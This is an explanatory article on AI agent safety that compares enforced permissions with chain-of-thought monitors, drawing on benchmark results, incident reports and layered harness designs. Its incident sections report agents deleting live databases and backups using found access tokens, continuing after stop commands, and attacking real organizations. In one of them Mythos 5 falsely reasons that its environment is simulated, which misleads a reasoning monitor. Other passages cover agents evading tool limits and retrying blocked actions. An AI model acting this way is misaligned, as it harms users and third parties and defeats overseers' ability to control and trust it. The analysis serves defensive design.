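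凤凰网科技 reports that in the test of monitors that see only actions, the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that developers should publish how much a monitor's performance improves when it can read the agent's reasoning. If that gain shrinks, either the reasoning has become less useful or monitors that see only actions have gotten better, and in both cases protecting the reasoning is worth less effort.

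### What the tests leave out

All of these experiments compare one monitor with another, and none includes a permission that blocks an action regardless of the monitor's verdict. Results for enforced permissions come from separate tests, such as one in which *AIRGuard* reduced successful attacks from 22% to 4%. A g-mean² of 0.8 and an attack success rate of 4% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which approach works better.

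Few of the models had any reason to hide what they were doing. MonitorBench includes prompts that tell the model to conceal the hint, but these prompts measure obedience to an instruction rather than a tendency to deceive unprompted. OpenAI also warns that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognize them as tests, and that monitors will have less misbehavior to find as models become better behaved.

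The score also doesn't account for how rare harmful actions are. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, which gives it a respectable g-mean² of 0.81. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful, it catches 9 of them and raises 999 false alarms. A company could hardly hold every flagged action for a person to review.

### Four incidents

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes business software for car-rental companies. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In that account, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed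 Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted the volume's backups. Railway later recovered the data.

The second case, from December 2025, is disputed. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, resolve an issue without intervening, and that it decided to delete and recreate the environment. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It adds that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

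The third is the July 2026 incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers all 122 runs of the exercise, with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

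The last is the group of cases in which Claude models attacked real organizations during security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three to come to light. In one, Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model compromised a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

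### Would a permission have stopped them?

An ordinary permission would have saved the PocketOS database. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, or to one environment within it, but the agent's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A delay would also have saved the database. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface.

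Amazon and the newspaper disagree about who was to blame, but they agree on this point. If a role with too much access caused the outage, as Amazon says, a correctly configured role would have prevented it whatever Kiro decided to do. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI's case is harder because the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. A rule would have had to allow downloads but block posting, creating accounts and contacting people. AISI is now building network controls of this kind.

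In three of the four cases, somebody had designed or intended the right restriction, but it was not in force. These cases support using permissions in principle, but they also show that permissions fail when people choose the broad token because it is easier, or assume that somebody else has sealed the network.

Some agents also get around restrictions that are in force. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behavior, including evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages and reaching data that should have required a token or a fee. The known cases had minimal real-world impact, but they show why a reference monitor has to cover every access.

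A limit that exists only in the conversation is even weaker. Huang retells how a researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It continued despite several stop commands until she ended the process manually. Letting the agent read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was lost.

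### Did the reasoning give a warning?

Two of the four incidents offer little to examine. The confession in Crane's title came after the deletion, so it could not have served as a warning, and Amazon did not mention Kiro's reasoning in its statement.

Anthropic's cases are more informative because the company replayed the records through its own monitors. These included the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode, which does not see the agent's reasoning, and an offline monitor, which reads the reasoning and reviews the agent's work afterward.

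| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of a set of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions. This is the reverse of OpenAI's result. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

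Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", which would have alarmed a reader. It then concluded that the internet was not real and used this to justify carrying on. The monitor needed to check the claim that the internet was not real against the tool results, which contained strong evidence that the systems were real.

The reasoning was essential in the case of the internal research model. The model's actions looked like a normal security exercise, which may be why auto mode blocked so few of them. The harm was also hard to see in the record until the model described it.

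Three incidents are too few to show which pattern is more common, but they do show that an agent's reasoning can make the same monitor much better or much worse, depending on whether the reasoning is accurate. The models in OpenAI's tests mostly gave accurate accounts of what they were doing, or none. Mythos 5 gave a false account, and a monitor that relies on a false account can do worse than one that has none.

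Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in security exercises because it would flag too much, so a high blocking rate in a replayed attack doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work. In a few further runs, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a block, which auto mode blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs. It reliably caught the behavior in the replays, but Anthropic built it in response to these incidents, so the replays are not an independent test.

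### How people found out

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to the title of TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and the damage was obvious. At that speed, only a check before the action ran, or a way to undo the deletion, could have helped.

AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network security, and AISI had no live monitor on the exercise. AISI says a live monitor could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. It is uncertain whether reading the agents' reasoning would have helped, because Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid justifications in it.

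Anthropic found its incidents much later. It discovered the first three, which dated back as far as April, in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. The review missed a set of runs that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found those runs in August while preparing records for outside investigators.

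None of the four incidents was discovered through a live alert from a monitor reading the agent's reasoning. But AISI's exercise had no such monitor, and Anthropic had no live monitoring of its runs, so the incidents can't show how well one would have worked. OpenAI's internal monitor, which reads the reasoning, has flagged many cases that were less serious.

### Why incidents are a biased sample

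When a permission blocks an attempted action, the agent gets an error message and usually nobody files a report. Actions that a monitor catches in time usually go unreported too. Reported incidents therefore show where defenses failed or were missing, but give almost no evidence of how often they worked.

The sample also overrepresents harm that is easy to see. Suppose agents carry out 100 unauthorized deletions and write 100 misleading summaries, and people notice 90 of the deletions and 5 of the summaries. Deletions make up 90 of the 95 known incidents. Someone who studied only the known incidents would conclude that a rule against unauthorized deletions could prevent about 95% of the harm, when it would prevent half. This bias makes permissions look more effective than they are, because the failures they handle best are also the ones that people notice most easily, and a scheming agent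 would have reason to prefer the others.

A wider search corrects some of this bias. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about attacks on outside systems, but the scan would miss an agent that falsified a result without going online.

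Publicity also affects which incidents enter the sample. Amazon issued its statement in reply to a newspaper, and Anthropic began looking only after a competitor's disclosure. Few companies publish how many runs they searched, so incident counts usually can't be converted into rates. The available figures differ enormously. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's first review found attacks in 6 of 141,006. Both figures come from exercises that instruct an agent to break into something, so they don't indicate how often an office assistant would cause harm.

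## How can the two be combined?

Checks on actions and checks on intent miss different things, which is a good reason to use both. Anthropic makes this case for auto mode, whose reviewer never reads the agent's reasoning. The reviewer can still block the action that a hidden bad aim leads to, while a monitor that reads the reasoning may find a bad aim behind an action that looks harmless. Korbak and colleagues also recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods because, like every known method, it misses some misbehavior. The benefit of combining layers depends on what each is allowed to decide and how often they fail on the same cases.

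### A layered design for the office assistant

The design first turns the employee's request into a grant that software can check. Here the grant covers moving forty named reports to the archive and sending one email to the six people on the team, and expires that evening. A model may draft the grant from the employee's message, but nothing the assistant reads later may add to it. The company's rules, such as a ban on deleting audit records, also apply, and the employee cannot waive them.

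The harness labels whatever the assistant then reads. It marks the reports as untrusted, since a stranger may have written part of one. A scanner can add a warning to a document that seems to contain instructions. The untrusted label stays on the content even if the scanner misses the instructions.

Each tool call goes through a rule check. Moving a listed report passes. Emailing the client list to an outside address fails because of the recipient, and logging in as an administrator fails because the grant doesn't include administrator credentials. Codex has a similar base layer of rules. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, with network access off by default, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that turning on the automated reviewer changes who answers those requests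 but not the sandbox's limits.

Some calls are too ambiguous for a rule. Suppose the employee also asked the assistant to delete duplicates, and it proposes to delete a price list that nearly matches another file. Whether a near-copy counts as a duplicate depends on what the employee meant, so the harness sends the call to a judge, a language model that receives the employee's messages, the call and some facts about the two files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A rule that lets the agent assign roles might have allowed this, but the reviewer detected that the role did not match the request.

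The harness can run a file move at once because the employee can reverse it. It holds the email until a person approves it, since nobody can take back a sent email. The approval should cover only that email. *From Intent to Execution Grant* specifies approvals of this sort, which apply to a single, complete action and work once. If the assistant rewrites the summary after the employee has approved it, the employee has to approve the new version. The specification includes a small reference program for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same approval arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The one-use rule therefore works in that program, but a company would still have to make sure that no other route leads to its mail server.

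The harness records every call, label and verdict in a log that the assistant cannot change. One monitor reads the assistant's reasoning alongside the log, and another reviewer compares the summary with the files. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated code review as this second type of check, a monitor of outputs that complements monitoring of actions, reasoning and internal activity. Reviews like these usually happen after the work is done. But the email is already waiting for approval, so both reviews can finish before it goes out, and even a slow monitor can help prevent harm that it could otherwise only report.

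### Why evidence of intent should only tighten the grant

Suppose the assistant finds the administrator's password and writes in its reasoning that it only wants to finish the archiving. This may well be true, but the harness should still refuse to let it use the password, because good intentions don't give it a right to the account. In three of the five office failures the assistant is trying to complete its task, so a check that was looser for well-meaning agents would allow those failures. A confused, hijacked or scheming agent can also easily write reassuring text.

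A written plan to mislead the team is much stronger evidence, and the harness can act on it by shrinking what the assistant may do. Let A be the grant, E the evidence about the agent's intent, and N(E) the set of actions that remain acceptable in light of that evidence. The assistant may then take only the actions in

A ∩ N(E), which is always a subset of A.

If the evidence is reassuring, N(E) contains every action, so the assistant keeps all the authority it was originally granted. If the evidence is worrying, N(E) might exclude sending email without a second person's approval. A monitor that misreads the reasoning can therefore hold up some of the company's work, but it cannot give the assistant authority beyond the original grant.

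Someone could exploit tightening by planting a sinister-sounding sentence in a document to make the monitor freeze the assistant. A mild response, such as holding one email, limits that damage better than ending the session. Once the harness has tightened the grant, only a person entitled to issue the grant should restore it. Otherwise, the assistant could get the restriction lifted through what it writes. The developer should also use alarms to restrict the agent, not to train it, since a model trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn not to state its intentions.

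The employee can still give the assistant new permissions, if the employee has the authority to do so. Such permission is not evidence about the assistant's aims. In practice, a model often has to decide whether the user has given permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex's reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user's authorization is sufficient.

Models make mistakes in this judgment. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, Anthropic's reviewer model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

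Authority can also grow when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer watching only the second agent would assume the work was authorized. Anthropic therefore reviews the instruction when the first agent issues it and, before the second agent returns its results, reviews everything it did.

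### A proved layer under a fallible one

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, show how much a developer can prove about such a design. Their example is an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses. Its contract limits it to the client's own web addresses, two read-only types of request, 10,000 requests in total and one dashboard for its reports. Before each effect, a monitor checks five conditions:

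- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- No prohibition covers it.
- The running total stays within the budget.
- Any declared disclosure goes to a permitted recipient.

If a page redirects the agent to another company's site, the first condition fails and the monitor blocks the request.

The main theorem is that, for any finite series of effects an agent proposes, the series that the monitor lets through always satisfies the contract. The proof takes the effects one at a time. An empty record satisfies the contract, a blocked effect leaves the record unchanged, and an allowed effect has just passed all five checks. The proof does not depend on what the agent wants, so it also holds for a hijacked or scheming agent. David and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

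Another theorem from David and colleagues supports the rule that evidence about intent may only tighten a contract. If a contract C′ is at least as strict as C in every respect, then any record that satisfies C′ also satisfies C. So if a false alarm moved the agent to a stricter contract, the original guarantee would still hold. David and colleagues leave contract changes during a task to future work, but their proof treats each effect separately, so it should extend to a mid-task switch to a stricter contract.

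They place a semantic layer above the proved one. It classifies intent, inspects the contents of requests and can ask a person about unclear cases. They describe this layer as bypassable and report no tests of it. They have not built the proved layer for a real system. The proved layer's guarantee holds only if every effect reaches the monitor and the system describes each effect correctly. The guarantee also doesn't cover the contents of permitted messages, so a contract for the office assistant could guarantee that the summary goes only to the team but not that the summary is true.

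### Permissions derived from the request

Someone has to write the contract, and a busy employee rarely will. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) derives the permissions from the employee's message. Its system produces a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action the request calls for, the records it concerns and the largest effect it justifies. If an employee asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate covers reading and summarizing. The system hides the export tool from the agent and rejects any call the agent still makes to it. Only the employee's message can shape the certificate, so an attached document cannot add permission to export.

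The certificate can remove permissions the company has set but cannot add any. Zhu and Wang sketch a proof of this that makes no assumptions about the model writing the certificate. A stronger property, that the agent stays within what the user asked for, holds only if the certificate is accurate.

In tests, the certificates often did not match the user's request. Three open models wrote certificates and proposed actions for 34 invented tasks, with three runs per task. In 198 runs with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system executed nothing unsafe but accepted 40 unsafe actions as drafts for a person to review. In 24 of the 40, the agent had raised an amount beyond what the user requested, and the certificate had no limit or one too weak to stop it. This is probably because the models often failed to identify which records a request covered. In a separate test, they identified the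 right kind of action for 73% to 85% of requests, but the right records for only 18% to 58%.

The zero is less impressive because the system also completed no harmless tasks without review, and a system that finishes nothing by itself will not finish anything harmful. It produced a usable draft in 36 of the 108 runs on harmless tasks, and the model's call was malformed in 67. Stronger models would probably write better calls and certificates, since the three tested were well behind the best current models.

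Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded runs with stricter rules for reading certificates. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but useful ones fell from 36 to 15. They wrote those rules after seeing the failures, so the gain in safety would probably be smaller on new tasks.

### Rules first, then judgment

In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes ordering rules and judgment through a mandate written by a responsible person. The mandate contains a goal, fixed rules, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date and the name of someone who decides anything outside it. For instance, a finance chief might let an agent recommend spending as long as the company keeps enough cash for six months, and add guidance that the agent should not rely on optimistic forecasts when cash is tight.

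In the first stage, a simple program applies the fixed rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate". Only allowed actions reach the second stage, so it can never reverse a refusal. There, another language model applies the guidance and can change "allow" to "escalate" or "deny". Suppose a purchase meets the six-month rule only because the agent assumed record sales. The first stage would allow it, and the second could send it to the finance chief. A record of all decisions links each recommendation to its evidence, so a change in the cash figure invalidates any recommendation based on the old one.

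Haryanto has neither built nor tested this system. In the proposed algorithm, the second model receives the mandate, the action and the agent's justification, but not the live evidence that the first stage uses, so the agent could win its approval with a persuasive justification. This weakness does limited harm because the rules are applied first, and the agent can only persuade the second model to approve actions that the rules already allow.

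### How much do two layers catch?

Suppose an action check misses 10% of harmful acts and a reasoning monitor misses 20%. If their misses are independent and either can block an action, the share of harmful acts that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the monitor misses 60% of the acts that the action check missed, the share rises to 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. The second layer still helps, but the company faces three times the harm it expected.

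False alarms add up too. Suppose the action check flags 0.5% of harmless actions and the monitor 1%. An action avoids both alarms with probability 0.995 × 0.99, so 100,000 harmless actions produce

100,000 × (1 − 0.98505) = 1,495 alarms.

An agent that makes 250 calls on a typical task would set off nearly four false alarms. If the harness blocks only when both layers agree, false alarms fall to 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 per 100,000 calls. But a harmful act then gets through if either layer misses it, which happens 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% of the time.

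| When the harness blocks | Harmful acts missed, independent layers | Harmful acts missed, overlapping layers | False alarms per 100,000 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer objects | 2% | 6% | 1,495 |
| Both layers object | 28% | 24% | 5 |

The alarm counts in the last column assume that the layers' false alarms are independent. A developer can also set the harness to hold an action for a closer look when one layer raises an alarm and end the session when two do. The harness would then hold 1,495 harmless actions but end a session by mistake only five times.

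Auto mode blocks an action only when two stages agree. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no result, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real, mostly routine tool calls and missed 6.6% of the actions in which Claude had gone too far. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

To calculate what a layer adds, a developer needs its miss rate on the cases that got past the other layers. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a rough figure for Auto-review. Injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on. The reviewer therefore missed about 31% of the attacks that the model had failed to resist. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so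 almost no attacks were left for the reviewer to catch. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### What makes layers fail together?

Layers that run on the same model are likely to share its blind spots. If one model serves as the agent, the judge and the reasoning monitor, a document that misleads the agent may mislead the other two. Using models from different developers should help, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. A fixed rule on recipients does not have this weakness, because the document's wording cannot change the address.

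Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same false information. When Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the monitor reading its reasoning accepted the claim and flagged almost nothing. An error in the grant can affect even more checks, because the rules, the judge and the person approving an action may all compare the action with the same grant. If the employee's request is wrongly turned into a grant for the whole Reports folder, all three may approve moving the whole folder. The judge should therefore read the employee's original message as well as the grant.

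A judge that reads text written by the agent has a third weakness, because the agent can try to persuade it. Anthropic removes the agent's messages for this reason, but a judge also needs context. After Apollo Research tested auto mode, Anthropic supplied some of this context by giving the judge facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts come from the system, so the agent has less chance to slant them. In the office example, the harness could give the judge a record of when each file was last opened and by how many people, which would save the sales team's price list.

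A scheming agent can look for an action that every layer will accept, in which case multiplying the layers' miss rates will underestimate how often it succeeds. When researchers tested layered arrangements against adversarial models, the layers did not stop every attempt.

### Delay and cost

Rules take very little time to apply. In a scripted test by Zhu and Wang, the gateway handled 95% of requests in under half a millisecond. When language models wrote the certificates and plans, the slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model. It therefore makes sense to let rules decide what they can and use models for the rest. Auto mode does this by letting the agent read files and edit the current project without consulting the reviewer. Its fast filter then decides most of the remaining calls, so the slower reasoning runs on only about one harmless call in twelve.

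A false alarm also does less harm if the agent can keep working. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands control to the user. But retries weaken the check. If a harmful action has a 10% chance of getting through and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The harness should therefore examine the next attempt more strictly after each block.

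### The limits of human approval

People stop reading permission prompts when they are asked about everything, which makes asking less safe than it seems. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless, so a high rate is not alarming in itself. To test how people respond to a dangerous one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

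Testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, they would have had to reject several times as many commands to match auto mode.

The counts can also be used to test whether the testers' misses were independent of auto mode's. The testers and auto mode stopped 137 of the same commands, and neither stopped 110. If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of these. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. Adding a person who sees every prompt would have lowered auto mode's miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

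Designs that turn risky actions into drafts depend heavily on human reviewers to prevent unsafe executions. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of Zhu and Wang's 40 unsafe drafts, about 35 would go ahead, though real reviewers might do much better with drafts than with a stream of commands. Because of this reliance on reviewers, Zhu and Wang count an unsafe draft as a failure, and warn that an attacker could wear reviewers down with plausible ones.

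People pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read plans. The office assistant should therefore ask the employee to confirm the grant at the start and the email at the end, and leave the forty file moves to the rules. The approval screen should show the exact recipients and text, and any differences between the summary and the files. Fewer requests also mean fewer delays. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

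This arrangement may gradually weaken the employee's ability to oversee the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automated systems erodes the critical thinking that oversight requires, and that developers tell users to check an agent's work without giving them the means to do it. They want developers to take the needs of overseers as seriously as the agent's abilities, and to counteract the loss of skill. Their position paper does not test whether these remedies work. But an employee who approves one summary a day and never opens the archive will eventually be unable to tell a good summary from a bad one. Occasionally asking the employee to check a summary against the files would help preserve that ability.

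Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the user is dishonest, the reviewer also has to be someone other than the user, because an employee who wants records deleted will approve the deletion.

The table sets the five office failures against the layers.

| Failure | Grant, labels and rules | Judge with context | Hold before irreversible actions | Review of reasoning and output | What remains uncovered |
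|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Block it unless another copy exists | May notice that people still use the file | A saved copy allows recovery | Can test the assumption that the file was a duplicate | A loss that nobody notices until the saved copy has expired |
| Planted instruction | Block the outside recipient | Finds no basis for the email in the request | Shows a person the recipient | May find the instruction in the reasoning | False content that a document slips into the permitted summary |
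| Dishonest user | Protect records under a retention rule | Little help, since the user asked for the deletion | Works if someone other than the user approves | The log shows who asked | Records that no rule protects |
| Administrator credential | Reject the login | Finds that nobody granted the credential | Rarely needed | May reveal the search for a password | A login route that bypasses the check |
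| Misleading summary | No help | Little help without the files | Gives reviewers time to compare the email with the files | May find the omission or the plan behind it | A plausible omission with innocent-looking reasoning |
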